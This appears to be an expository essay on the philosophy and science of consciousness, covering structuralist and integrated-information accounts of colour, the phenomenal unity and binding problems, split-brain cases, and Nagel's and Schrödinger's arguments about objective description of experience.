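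Hendren and colleagues describe the Yoneda lemma, the result from category theory that inspired this view. A category consists of objects and the mappings between them. The lemma implies that two objects with the same pattern of mappings to everything in the category are isomorphic, which means that nothing within the category distinguishes them. Naotsugu Tsuchiya (one of Kawakita's co-authors) and Hayato Saigo apply this to experiences. But someone has to choose which mappings to include before the lemma can be applied. If the category records only similarities, two experiences could be interchangeable within it and still feel different in a way it leaves out.

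The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's view that physics describes only the structure of the world. He pointed out that saying only that some things have a certain structure says almost nothing about them, because any large enough collection can have it. We could take a cup, a spoon, a shoe and a key and declare that the cup and the shoe are 8 apart, the spoon and the key 9 apart, and so on down the column of uneven ratings. The four objects would then have the same structure as Ana's colours. Unlike in the symmetry problem, the structure leaves no doubt about which object corresponds to red, but the cup doesn't feel like red.

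A structuralist will say that this invented relation doesn't count, because only real similarities matter. But she then has to say which similarities she means. If they are similarities in how colours *feel*, she has used the notion of experience that she wanted to explain. If they are similarities in how a system sorts and compares colours, her view is a form of functionalism and faces the usual objections.

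Kawakita and colleagues report that large language models' judgements of colour similarity can match those of typical human viewers, even without labels. They don't conclude that the models see colours, and Allen agrees that this wouldn't follow. The models learn from text by people who do see colours, so it isn't surprising that they reproduce the pattern of judgements. But this shows that a system can acquire that pattern without looking at anything.

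Allen raises a similar objection to inferring that people see the same colours. A person who sees red differently might see every other colour differently too, and all the relations between colours could stay the same. This is conceivable if a colour has some quality beyond its relations to other colours, which structuralists deny. The matching experiments can't decide between Allen and the structuralists, because both sides predict the same ratings.

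### Putting the structure inside the colour

In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) agree that all quality is structure but think the structure is inside each experience. On this view, red feels as it does because of its own internal structure, and it resembles orange because orange has a similar one. Their proposal comes from integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects in the brain.

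To find this structure, researchers would take a system of connected units, such as neurons, in its current state and examine every subset. A subset contributes a *causal distinction* if it has a cause and an effect within the system that do not reduce to those of its parts. *Causal relations* link distinctions whose causes or effects overlap.

The theory's account of visual space shows how this might explain a quality. Any region of the visual field includes smaller regions, overlaps with its neighbours and is part of larger regions. Grasso and colleagues find the same arrangement in a simple grid of units. Three neighbouring units, C, D and E, form a distinction whose cause and effect are both over those same three units. A distinction over D, E and F would share D and E with the first, just as neighbouring regions of space share an area. People can compare the two structures because they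 can notice the parts of the space they see.

Colour is harder because nobody can find parts in the redness of red. Grasso and colleagues suggest that each colour corresponds to a structure, called a kernel, that comes from a small group of densely connected cells in visual cortex. No one has calculated a kernel for a real colour. Hendren and colleagues call the colour kernel a placeholder for now, because introspection gives no clue to its structure. Researchers also know too little about the relevant cells, and the calculation would be very demanding, but Hendren and colleagues think these two problems are easier to overcome than the lack of introspective clues.

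Hendren and colleagues propose calculating simplified kernels for many hues, measuring how similar the kernels are, and checking whether the pattern matches people's similarity ratings. Kernels are complicated, so two of them could be similar in brightness or saturation rather than hue. The researchers would therefore look for the part of the kernel that reproduces the ratings for hue.

Searching through enough parts could therefore produce a match by chance. A fairer test would be to choose the relevant part using some of the hues and then predict the ratings for the others. It would be even more impressive if the same part, calculated from the cells of colour-blind people, predicted that red and green would lie closer together.

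The proposal avoids Newman's problem for the physical structure, because it specifies a real causal relation between cells, which can't be created by declaration in the way that one can declare a cup to be 8 away from a shoe. But it still has to explain why a particular causal structure feels like red. Hendren and colleagues say that their theory offers more than a bare claim that experience and causal structure are identical, because it starts from features of experience and looks for causal counterparts. This is at least partly true for space, where both the experience and the causal structure have regions and overlaps. The experience of red has no parts to compare, so they have to infer that the approach will work there because it worked elsewhere. Even if the kernels reproduced all the ratings, that would only be another match between relations.

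Mary, in her black-and-white room, could in principle calculate the kernel for red but would apparently still not know what red looks like. Supporters could reasonably answer that calculating a structure is different from having it in one's own brain, but any physicalist who identifies red experiences with brain states can already give that answer.

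## Would explaining how features are joined explain why experience is unified?

Someone looking at a red circle and a square sees the red and the round outline as parts of one thing, and both shapes as parts of one scene. She may also hear traffic and feel her chair, and all of this seems to belong to a single experience. Phenomenal unity is the fact that a subject's experiences at one time are parts of a single overall experience. Chalmers counts the integration of information as an easy problem, so he expects neuroscience to explain how her brain pairs red with the circle. But he and several others think this would still not explain why she has one experience of the scene rather than many separate ones.

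### Binding a stimulus and binding an experience

Revonsuo (1999), in *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, separates two things that researchers call binding. Stimulus-related binding is whatever the brain does to represent features as coming from one object, whether or not the person is conscious of it. Consciousness-related binding is whatever produces a unified object in someone's experience. Both happen together in ordinary seeing, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

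Features can be joined without unified experience, and unified experience can occur without joined features. The cats in which Gray, Singer and colleagues found synchronised firing were under anaesthetic. Their brains responded differently to one long bar and to two separate ones, but presumably the cats experienced neither. A random-dot stereogram is a flat pattern of dots in which people can see a solid shape, so they experience a unified object although there is none on the page. People also experience such objects in dreams.

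Suppose a machine in a toy factory photographs pieces on a conveyor belt and stores a list of features for each one, such as "red, circle" for piece 1 and "green, square" for piece 2. It drops the red circles into one box and the green squares into another. The machine has solved its feature-binding problem, and an engineer can explain how. Most people would say it has no experience, but the engineer's explanation would be the same if the machine had one experience of both pieces, or a separate experience for each entry in its lists.

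Unity can also survive when binding goes wrong. Someone who sees a blue T as brown still seems to have a single experience of a wrongly coloured scene. Revonsuo describes patients who see the eyes, nose and mouth of a face clearly but can't put them together as a face, and others who recognise an object but can't say where it is. He concludes that many partly independent mechanisms bind the contents of experience. Each disorder removes one kind of organisation from what the patient sees, but neither obviously leaves the patient with several experiences instead of one.

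Eric LaRock discusses two of the proposed mechanisms, synchrony and attention, in *Disambiguation, binding, and the unity of visual consciousness*. They might help the brain settle which features belong to which object, but he doubts that this is enough to explain the unity of visual consciousness.

### An experience that contains other experiences

In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) try to say what phenomenal unity is. Experiences can be unified because they are directed at the same object, as the viewer's experiences of red and of roundness are, or because they represent things in the same space, as when she sees the circle to the left of the square. But a mood needn't be about an object or have a location, and it still seems to be part of her overall experience. All these experiences are unified in the sense that they are hers, but that is true by definition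 and tells us nothing about them.

Bayne and Chalmers base their own definition on the idea that one experience can *subsume* another, which roughly means contain it. Let A be the viewer's experience of the circle and B her experience of the traffic noise. A and B are phenomenally unified if there is something it is like to have both together, and this includes what it is like to have each. The combined experience then subsumes A and B. Bayne and Chalmers think it plausible that everything a subject experiences at one time must be unified like this, so that there is always one total experience that subsumes the rest. They call this the unity thesis and say they are not certain it is true.

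The thesis is not trivial. Anyone who has experiences A and B is automatically in the state of having both, but it doesn't follow that there is anything it is like to be in that state. For example, suppose one person looks at a red circle while a friend on the telephone looks at a green square. Between them they have both experiences, and by talking they can work out that the shapes have different colours, but it seems that nobody experiences the circle and the square together.

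Bayne and Chalmers contrast phenomenal unity with access unity. Two contents are access-unified if a person can use them jointly in speech, reasoning and the control of action. This kind of unity can fail. In 1960 George Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second and then played a tone to indicate which row people should report. They got about 3.3 of the four letters right, whichever row it was. Since they didn't know in advance which row they would have to report, roughly ten of the twelve letters must have been available just after the flash. But when Sperling asked for the whole array, they reported only 4.5 letters, so they could access any one row but not all three together.

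There is presumably still something it is like to see the whole array, whether the letters look sharp or hazy, so Bayne and Chalmers see no reason to think the experience lacked unity. They allow that the results have other explanations, for instance that reporting some letters destroys access to the rest. But even if the case is only possible, it shows that a failure of joint access doesn't entail a failure of phenomenal unity.

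This divides the binding problem in two. One part is to explain how the brain makes colour and shape jointly available, so that the viewer can report a red circle rather than just red and a circle. The other is to explain why she *experiences* them together. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, distinguish the second part from the hard problem. The hard problem is to explain why a brain process comes with any experience, and the phenomenal binding problem is to explain why it comes with one complex experience rather than many simple ones. If a law of nature gave every active cell in visual cortex a tiny experience, that would solve the hard problem in a way, but it would make the phenomenal binding problem worse.

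Someone who thinks that experience is a function will not accept that joining features and unifying experience are separate problems. On that view, features are experienced together if they are jointly available to speech, memory and action, so explaining the mechanism also explains the unity. The case for a separate problem of phenomenal unity is therefore only as strong as the case that experience is more than a function. Anyone who accepts that case has to explain the unity as well as the mechanism.

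### Patients with divided brains

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. Bayne and Chalmers describe what happens when a split-brain patient sees a picture of a cat on the left and a dog on the right. The patient reports seeing only a dog. The left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, may slowly write "CAT", and the right hand sometimes crosses the word out.

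Philosophers have interpreted such cases in at least four ways:

- The patient's skull contains two subjects, one for each hemisphere. This is compatible with the unity thesis, because each subject could have a unified experience.
- There is one subject with two separate streams of experience.
- The patient's consciousness is partly unified. The experiences of the cat and of the dog are each unified with the same background mood but not with each other.
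- The ordinary idea of a subject, which was never meant for such cases, breaks down.

Partial unity is especially hard to imagine, but Susan Hurley replied that this is no argument against it. To imagine it, we would have to imagine what it is like to be partly unified, and if there is no single overall experience, there is no such thing to imagine.

Bayne and Chalmers propose another interpretation. All the direct evidence concerns access, and Sperling's experiment suggests that access can fail while the experience stays whole. So the patient may have one experience that includes both the cat and the dog, but be unable to access both together. If so, she is badly wrong about her own mind, because she sincerely says that she sees only a dog while also having an experience of a cat. They answer that people are often wrong about their experiences and that brain damage could make the errors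 much larger. Their interpretation is coherent, but it protects the unity thesis from almost any finding, because researchers can learn about a patient's experience only through what the patient says and does.

In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues described two patients who did not fit the classic pattern. They were good at reporting whether a shape had appeared anywhere in view, and roughly where, whether they answered in words or with either hand. But they couldn't compare a shape on the left side of their visual field with one on the right. Pinto's team concluded that splitting the brain divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

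Lukas Volz and Michael Gazzaniga replied that information might have reached the other hemisphere in more ordinary ways. Deeper connections between the hemispheres survive the operation, and each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side. One hemisphere can also pick up clues from what the other does, such as moving the eyes towards the shape. Such clues could easily indicate that something appeared at the upper left but carry too little detail to compare two shapes. The patients had also had many years since surgery to learn to use these clues.

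Two hemispheres that cooperate well could produce the same answers as a single perceiver. Pinto's results count against the simple view that each hemisphere sees and controls only its own half of the world. They are weaker evidence about how many experiences the patients had. In Bayne and Chalmers's terms, the patients had joint access to some information but not to other information, and neither finding settles what it was like to be them.

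Later work suggests that coordination between the hemispheres doesn't decline in proportion to the number of fibres cut. In a brain-imaging study published in 2025, Tyler Santander, Gazzaniga and colleagues found that about a centimetre of remaining fibres at the back of the corpus callosum was enough to keep activity in the two hemispheres well coordinated. If experience divides at all, it may do so only when almost all the fibres are cut.

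### Unity through broadcasting

According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously and in parallel, and their results compete for access to a network of cells with long connections, especially in the frontal and parietal lobes. This network, the workspace, amplifies the winning information and makes it available throughout the brain. Because the workspace holds little at a time and every process receives the same contents, the processes behind speech, memory and hand movements all use the same information about the red circle. This is a good explanation of why the viewer can name the circle, reach for it and remember it as one thing.

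Workspace theory explains access unity. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of its main developers, describe their account of what consciousness is as purely computational. If Sperling's volunteers really experienced all twelve letters in detail, then experience includes more than the workspace can hold, and broadcasting can't be what unifies it. A workspace theorist can reply that the volunteers only thought they saw every letter in detail, and that the unreported letters were held outside the workspace and were not yet conscious. We can't use people's own impressions to decide between these accounts, because both predict that people will say they saw the whole array.

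### Unity as a condition of existing

Integrated information theory starts from the unity of experience. One of its axioms is that every experience is irreducible, meaning that it isn't just a collection of separate experiences. Even feeling scattered is a unified experience, because someone has to experience the scattered parts together to notice that they don't fit. According to the theory, a physical system can have this property only if its causes and effects don't reduce to those of its parts. A quantity called φ measures how far the whole system's cause and effect go beyond what its parts would account for separately. A system whose two halves don't influence each other has a φ of zero.

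Many overlapping groups of cells will have some φ, so the theory also needs a rule for deciding which of them are conscious. Here are some invented values for a tiny network:

| Group of units | φ |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 4 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 3 |
| A, B | 2 |
| E, F | 1 |

Among groups that share any units, the theory counts only the one with the highest φ, which it calls a complex. A, B, C and D form a complex, which excludes the larger group and the pair A and B. E and F share nothing with it, so they can form a small complex of their own. Each complex has its own experience, which ends where the complex does. This would explain why the cerebellum seems to contribute nothing to the viewer's experience, since its circuits mostly have little influence on one another.

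As Percy and Gómez-Emilsson interpret the theory, it answers the worry about many tiny experiences by claiming that only whatever has the most irreducible causal power exists. Once A, B, C and D form a complex, they no longer exist as separate entities that could have experiences of their own. This explains why there is one experience rather than four. But the explanation depends on a principle about existence that few people would accept for any other reason, and the claim that a complex *is* an experience remains an assumption.

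The theory also predicts that as a surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, the φ of the whole brain's main complex falls until a group within one hemisphere has a higher φ than any group spanning both. At that point, one experience becomes two. Cutting a single fibre could make the difference, though the patient's behaviour might hardly change.

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson point out a similar problem in healthy brains. Which group has the highest φ depends on which cells are active, so it can change from moment to moment even if the connections stay the same. Suppose the φ of the group A, B, C and D stays at 4, while that of another group elsewhere in the brain, W, X, Y and Z, rises from 3 to 5. If the viewer's experience stays with the first group, her brain now contains a greater consciousness that isn't hers. If it goes with the highest φ, it has jumped to a group that shares no cells with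 the first and has no direct connection to it. One way out is to deny that any self lasts from one moment to the next, so nothing has to jump. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson don't regard any of these options as fatal to the theory, but each gives up something that its supporters might want to keep.

### Testing the two theories against each other

Nobody can calculate φ for a human brain, so researchers have to test consequences that are easier to measure. In 2025, a group called the Cogitate Consortium published the joint experiments by supporters of the two theories in *Nature*. One of the predictions the group tested bears on unity. The team showed 256 people clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They measured brain activity with scanners or, in some epilepsy patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

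Supporters of integrated information theory place the main complex towards the back of the cortex. They predicted that areas there would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw a picture, for example by linking cells that respond to faces with cells in early visual areas that respond to simpler features. Activity in some of these areas did last as long as the picture, but the team didn't find the sustained synchrony.

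The results also troubled workspace theorists, who had predicted a burst of activity in prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, as the workspace updated its contents. The second burst was mostly missing. Prefrontal activity carried information about what kind of thing people saw, but much less about some other details, such as which way a face was turned. That is hard to square with the idea that broadcasting unifies experience, since people could see which way the face was turned. But they may not have been paying attention to it, and the recordings could have missed a faint signal.

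The missing synchrony agrees with a much smaller experiment that Revonsuo and colleagues reported in 1997. Eight people looked at a random-dot stereogram while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The power of the rhythm around 40 cycles a second was no higher while they steadily saw the three-dimensional shape than while they saw only dots. It did rise briefly, between 500 and 300 milliseconds before they pressed a button to report the shape. Revonsuo thinks that synchrony helps construct the unified object but doesn't maintain it. But pressing a button takes a few hundred milliseconds, so the rise may have come when people first saw the shape rather than before.

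Together these findings make it less likely that seeing a unified object requires lasting synchrony in the gamma range. This is a limited setback for integrated information theory, because synchrony was only a stand-in for integration and the electrodes were placed where doctors needed them, not across the whole posterior cortex. The experiments also couldn't have shown why experience is unified. As far as anyone knows, each person had one overall experience throughout, so there was no divided experience to compare it with.

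### Where does one experience end?

Any account of how the contents of experience join must also explain why the joining stops, which is called the boundary problem. The viewer's brain cells affect one another, but they also affect her muscles, the air in the room and the brain of whoever hears her say "red". If exchanging signals were enough for phenomenal unity, two people talking on the telephone would share an experience. The Qualia Research Institute's *Reflections on Fusions of Consciousness* describes a view that counts any causal connection, or any link between parts of a network, as a form of binding. This makes binding easy to explain, but it also means that very many things are bound even though nobody believes they have a single experience.

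Percy and Gómez-Emilsson raise two more problems for the idea that information processing alone unifies experience. First, the brain processes a lot of information that people are never aware of, even though it is connected to what they are aware of. Second, the brain processes information at many levels at once, in molecules, neurons, groups of neurons and whole brain areas, but the viewer seems to have an experience at only one of them.

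Percy and Agarwal (2026), in *The phenomenal binding problem for neural networks*, argue that neural networks, as usually described, lack a basis for phenomenal binding. In the usual description, each unit multiplies its inputs by the strengths of its connections, adds them up and passes on a number. Suppose a unit for red sends 0.8 and a unit for circles sends 0.6 to a third unit, which responds to any total above 1. The third unit receives 1.4 and so signals a red circle. The network has joined the features as far as its later behaviour is concerned. But the description includes only three units with a number each, and nothing in it suggests that the three make up one experience or that other units aren't part of that experience.

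We can describe neurons in the same way, and people do have unified experiences. So either the usual description leaves out something physical that matters, or unity belongs to the whole pattern rather than its parts. The second answer is reasonable, since a traffic jam is real although no single car contains it. But a traffic jam has no exact edge, and it makes little difference whether someone counts one long jam or two short ones. It is much harder to believe that whether the viewer has one experience or two depends on how someone chooses to count.

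The slicing problem also concerns how to count experiences. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) includes it among 14 challenges to consciousness in digital machines. Imagine a computer that uses water in pipes instead of electric current, and whose calculations produce an experience. An engineer slides a thin wall down the middle of every pipe and valve, so that each half carries out the same calculations as before. If there are now two experiences, the wall has doubled their number without changing what the machine computes. If there is still one, then two separate machines running the same program side by side might also have only one between them. A defender of computational theories can accept the doubling, since there are now two machines instead of one, but must then say how many experiences there are when the wall is half in place.

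Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, proposes using such problems to design networks in which a unified consciousness would be impossible or very unlikely. He aims to give people better grounds for thinking these machines aren't conscious. The approach would work only if every experience has to be unified and designers knew which physical property unity requires, and there is no agreement on either.

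Field theories of consciousness look for that property in the electromagnetic field that the brain's electrical activity creates. Neurons are separate cells, but their fields overlap and add up to one field with a value at every point. Supporters think this makes the field a better candidate for unified experience than a set of separate cells. LaRock and Jones argue in *How Subjects Can Emerge from Neurons* that synchrony and synapses can't account for a unified subject, and other writers give similar reasons for turning to fields.

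A field makes the boundary problem harder, though, because it weakens with distance but never quite ends. The viewer's field merges with the fields of her telephone and anyone sitting beside her. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggested in 2023 that the shape of the field could supply the missing boundaries. Magnetic field lines near the Sun sometimes break and rejoin to form closed loops, and something similar in the brain might separate a region of the field from its surroundings. Such a region would have a definite boundary that doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. But no one has shown that the brain's field contains regions like this, or that they appear and disappear with consciousness. Even if someone did, that wouldn't explain why a closed region of a field should have an experience.

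### Does everything have to come together?

Dennett thinks these theories are trying to explain something that doesn't happen. He used the name "Cartesian theatre" for a supposed place in the brain where the results of separate processes come together for someone to see. Few scientists believe in such a place, but he argued that many still think as if it existed, for example when they ask at what moment a piece of information enters consciousness. In his alternative, the multiple drafts model, different parts of the brain settle different questions at different times. Once one part has detected that the circle is red, the brain doesn't have to present the result again to an inner audience.

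Dennett's best-known example uses an experiment by Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau. A red spot flashes for 150 milliseconds, and after a gap of 50 milliseconds a green spot flashes a short distance away. People see one spot that moves across and changes from red to green about halfway. They can't have seen the change to green before the green spot came on. Perhaps the brain delayed the whole experience until it had filled in the movement, or perhaps people first experienced two separate flashes and their memory of them changed almost at once. Dennett argued that both explanations predict exactly the same reports and the same brain activity, so there is no fact about which is true. If so, there is no exact moment at which the green became conscious.

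Anatomical evidence supports his point about the place. *Evolution, perception, and the mind* notes that scientists know the main function of the various cortical areas, and that none has room for the large, detailed map of the scene that people seem to see. But phenomenal unity doesn't require such a map. Bayne and Chalmers define it by what it is like to have several experiences together, wherever in the brain they occur, and they explicitly don't claim that it depends on a single area or mechanism. The moving spot is a more serious challenge, because they define unity for experiences *at a time*. If there is no fact about exactly when an experience occurs, it may sometimes be unclear which experiences have to be unified.

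Dennett goes further and argues that much of the apparent unity of consciousness is an illusion. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson reply that the problem survives even if he is mostly right. They argue that anyone who has ever experienced two words on a page together has had an experience with more than one part, and something must explain how those parts came to be in one experience. Dennett could say that the person merely *judges* that she experiences both words. The disagreement is then the same as the one about illusionism, which is about whether seeming to have an experience is anything more than judging that one has it.

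Some researchers also doubt that experience is continuous. *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness*, an article in The Transmitter, attributes the field's lack of progress to the assumption that waking life is a stream of conscious representations, and suggests that experience may be much less regular. Michael Herzog and colleagues have argued from experiments that the brain collects information unconsciously for up to about 450 milliseconds before producing a conscious percept. In one of their displays, a small sideways break in one line appears to belong to later lines that have no break. A second break in the opposite direction, even one shown a few hundred milliseconds later, can cancel the first, and people then can't report either.

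This would be consistent with the moving spot, since the red and green flashes would fall within one such period and the brain could work out the movement before anything became conscious. It would also make the jump between complexes less of a problem for integrated information theory, because no continuous experience would have to move from one group of cells to another. But the viewer would still see the red circle and the green square together in a single percept, which is just as hard to explain if experience is an irregular series as if it is a continuous stream.

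## Can consciousness be described objectively?

Physicists describe a red surface by the light it reflects, and anyone who understands the measurements can check them, including someone who is colour-blind. It is less clear that anyone could describe the experience of red this way. The question has three versions, which may have different answers. Can scientists study experience with methods whose results others can check? Can they say what an experience is like in terms that people who have never had it could understand? And could a description of the whole world from no particular point of view include experience?

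We can test each answer by asking what a woman blind from birth could learn from it about red. Her hearing and touch are normal, and she can read everything ever written about colour.

### Why there is no yellow in physics

In *Mind and Matter* (1958, included in the volume *What Is Life*), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger argues that experience is missing from the scientific picture of the world because scientists leave it out at the start. People build the picture from what they see, hear and feel, but to keep the task manageable, they leave themselves out and describe the world as if they were only looking on. Schrödinger calls this objectivation.

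Schrödinger thinks people overlook the step because their own bodies remain part of the world they describe. Other people's bodies are part of it too, and each presumably has a mind, so it seems natural to put minds back in as things inside heads. He thinks this leads to two mistakes. People are surprised that the physicist's world has no colour or sound, and they search in vain for the place where the mind acts on the body.

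Schrödinger's main example is yellow light, which a physicist describes as electromagnetic waves about 590 nanometres long. The physicist would say that yellow is not part of this description, but that such waves give a person with healthy eyes the sensation of yellow. Some mixtures of quite different wavelengths do too. Schrödinger doubts that a physiologist could do better. She might discover exactly which nerve cells are active when someone sees yellow, but her description of them would not include yellow, and the same activity might conceivably have produced a sweet taste.

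Physicists can measure the wavelength of light without relying on the colour they see. They pass the light through a grating, a plate with thousands of fine lines to the inch, and calculate the wavelength from the spacing of the lines and the angle at which the light emerges. Schrödinger had anomalous colour vision, but this would not have affected such a measurement. Someone still has to read the scale, however, so all of physics depends on perception, even though physicists' descriptions contain none of the qualities people perceive. Schrödinger finds the same idea in Democritus, who in the fifth century BC imagined the senses telling the intellect that it could not defeat them because its evidence came from them.

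Schrödinger's argument doesn't yet show that physics is incomplete. A theory can rest on observations without containing them, just as a complete map can leave out the surveyor's notes it was based on. A description of nerve cells could also leave out yellow even if their activity is an experience of yellow, just as a list of pixel values can describe a picture of a circle without mentioning circles. To rule this out, Schrödinger needs the further claim that the same activity could have come with a sweet taste, which is close to the assumption behind the zombie argument. But he gives a good reason for caution. If physicists succeeded partly by ignoring how things look, their success is weak evidence that the same approach will explain how things look.

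Schrödinger's own solution was to abandon the division between subject and object and hold that there is really only one mind. Latten (2025), in *Schrödinger's Doctrine of Identity*, traces this to Advaita Vedānta, a school of Indian philosophy that Schrödinger encountered through Arthur Schopenhauer's writings. Schrödinger granted that he was talking about religion rather than science. Even if he were right, it would still be unclear why light of 590 nanometres looks yellow.

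### Bats, Martians and lightning

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (2024), a reissue of his 1974 essay, the philosopher Thomas Nagel explains why experience might resist the methods of physics. Most bats find their way by making rapid shrieks and detecting the echoes. They can judge the distance, size, shape and movement of things from these echoes about as well as people can by sight. Presumably there is something it is like to do this. But someone who imagines hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in her mouth learns only what it would be like for *her* to behave like a bat.

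Nagel thinks people cannot know what the bat's experience is like, or even form an adequate idea of it, because to do so they would have to take up the bat's point of view. A point of view in this sense is a type that similar creatures share, so people can often understand each other's experiences. How far creatures share a point of view is a matter of degree. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking or tapping a cane, and Nagel suggests that someone who knew what this was like might be able to imagine roughly what bat sonar is like.

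Nagel's bat example matters to physicalism because scientists usually make progress by relying less on a particular point of view. For Nagel, a description is more objective the less it depends on the senses of a particular kind of creature. A Martian without sight could never grasp the ordinary human idea of lightning, which depends on how the flash looks, but could understand the electrical discharge as well as any human physicist. The more objective description gets closer to what lightning really is, because the flash is only how it appears to people. But describing the experience of red in the same way leaves out how red appears, which is what scientists wanted to explain.

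Nagel thinks that nobody yet understands how physicalism could be true, much as an early Greek philosopher could not have understood the statement that matter is energy. He doesn't conclude from this that physicalism is false. People can have evidence for something they don't understand. Suppose someone who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. He has good reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, but no idea how that could be.

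### Does a subjective way of knowing need a subjective fact?

One objection is that Nagel infers what experience is from how people know about it. Someone with her eyes shut can feel where her arm is in a way nobody else can, but the position of her arm is an ordinary physical fact. Similarly, an experience of red could be an ordinary brain state that the person having it knows about in a special way.

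The objection is right that the inference is invalid. Nagel could reply that the arm is like the lightning. We can describe the arm's position completely without mentioning how it feels, but the way red looks is part of what we are trying to describe. A physicalist will answer that a description of the brain state doesn't leave out the look of red, because the look of red *is* that brain state. Nagel's argument can't rule this out, but it does show that physicalists must explain how two such different ideas could be about one thing, as Levine also demanded.

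Nagel gives part of the explanation in a footnote. People imagine a brain state by imagining that they perceive it, but they imagine an experience by putting themselves into a state that resembles it. These two kinds of imagination work independently, so people can always imagine the experience without the brain state, even if neither could occur without the other. This is a good reason to distrust zombie arguments that rely on imagination. It is a weaker objection to Chalmers's version, which relies on whether reasoning could rule zombies out.

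*The Limits of Objectivity* (Nagel, 1979) makes Nagel's position easier to defend by treating objectivity as a method of understanding. On this view, beliefs and knowledge are what is primarily objective, and truths are objective only because people can understand them by that method. When Nagel says that not all of reality is objective, he means that people understand some of it better from a less detached standpoint. This is compatible with the objection, because it leaves open whether experiences are made of anything unusual. But it is also a weaker claim than many readers have taken from his bat example.

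### Describing red to someone who has never seen it

At the end of the 1974 essay, Nagel proposed an *objective phenomenology*, which would describe experiences, at least in part, to beings who could not have them. He suggested trying to explain sight to a person blind from birth, and he expected the approach to work best for the structure of perception. Tümkaya (2020), in *A Novel Reading of Thomas Nagel's "Challenge" to Physicalism*, argues that the proposal is central to Nagel's purpose, which was to find a way of including consciousness in science. Nagel's preface to the reissue supports this reading, since he complains there that readers have wrongly taken him to put consciousness entirely beyond the reach of science.

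The philosopher Andrew Lee counts a fact about experience as objective if someone could understand it whatever kinds of experience she was capable of having. By this definition, an objective description couldn't include the fact that red looks like *this*, but it could include facts about structure, such as how many independent ways a set of experiences can vary, or whether one experience is part of another. Understanding these facts takes only mathematical ideas and the general idea of an experience, which any conscious being could in principle have. Suppose aliens have two senses unlike any of ours. Experiences from one sense vary in seven independent ways, and those from the other have exactly the same pattern as human colours. We wouldn't know fully what either was like, but we would know something about both.

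The blind woman could learn a good deal in this way. Colours vary in hue, saturation and brightness, so she could think of them as points in a three-dimensional space and use people's similarity ratings to work out roughly where red lies. She could also learn how colours differ from sounds. Schrödinger points out that red and green light can mix to give a single yellow, in which nobody can see the red or the green. Two notes played together never merge into one note of intermediate pitch, and musical people can hear both.

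That is probably more useful to her than the old comparison of red to the sound of a trumpet, which Nagel dismissed. *Toward an objective phenomenological vocabulary* (2013) defends a version of the comparison, using terms from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce to argue that seeing scarlet and hearing a trumpet's blare share a structure. If they do, the blind woman learns something true about scarlet from the comparison. But a description of that structure fits both experiences equally well, so she needs further facts, such as the one about mixing, to learn how they differ. If all those facts concern structure, they might also fit some experience that is nothing like red.

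A structuralist about qualia would say that a complete description of the structure leaves nothing out. On this view, the blind woman would know what red is like even if she could never picture it. Lee doesn't go that far, and he thinks structural facts leave an explanatory gap of their own. Scientists might know every physical fact about an unfamiliar animal, and that it was conscious, and still wonder whether its experiences varied in one way or in ten. This gap is less convincing than the usual one, because if the animal could sort smells along ten independent scales, it would be odd to suppose its experiences of them varied in only one way. Nagel himself suggested that the features of experience people can describe objectively might also be the easiest to explain physically.

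### What are reports evidence of?

Scientists already study experience by public methods. Chalmers describes experiments in which Nikos Logothetis and colleagues showed monkeys a different picture in each eye. People shown two pictures this way usually see one for a while and then the other, although the pictures don't change. The monkeys learned to signal which picture they were seeing. Cells in V1 mostly responded to the pictures shown, whichever one the monkeys signalled, while activity in the inferior temporal cortex changed with the signals. The researchers had to assume that monkeys are conscious and that the signals matched what they experienced.

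Researchers can also check some reports. People with one form of synaesthesia say they see colours when they look at ordinary black letters or numbers. Vilayanur Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard found that certain patterns of such characters stood out for people with synaesthesia but not for others. We would expect this if they really see the colours, rather than only associating each character with a colour.

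Dennett's method, *heterophenomenology*, treats what people say as data about how things seem to them. Researchers record the reports and stay neutral about whether they are true, much as an anthropologist can record a people's beliefs about a forest god without deciding whether there is one. The researchers then try to explain why people believe what they report. Chalmers goes further and treats a report as evidence of the experience it describes, unless there is some reason to doubt it. He admits that nobody can test this assumption directly, but says the same of physicists' assumption that perception reflects an external world.

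Dennett takes the same view of bats. According to The Ethics Centre's *What is it like to be a bat*, he thinks outside observers could discover the most important features of a bat's consciousness. For example, experiments could show which differences between echoes a bat notices and which it ignores.

The blind woman could practise heterophenomenology as well as anyone, because she needs only reports and measurements. She could learn that people quickly spot one red item among grey ones, that they say red is more like orange than green, and how their brains lead them to say so. Dennett would say that this could eventually tell her everything about how red seems to people. Chalmers would say that she had learned what people believe and say about red, but still didn't know what seeing red is like. The method can't settle this disagreement, because its users stay neutral on whether the reports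 are true.

In *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, Love (2026) argues that all these methods miss experience itself. Scientific findings must not depend on anyone's perspective, he says, but experience exists only from a perspective, so a science of experience is a category error. He suggests testing claims about consciousness by replacing the word "consciousness" with "the Meaning of Life" and seeing whether they become absurd. Scientists can survey what people find meaningful, and they can study what people report and what happens in their brains under anaesthetic, but in his view this research doesn't capture the meaning of life or consciousness itself.

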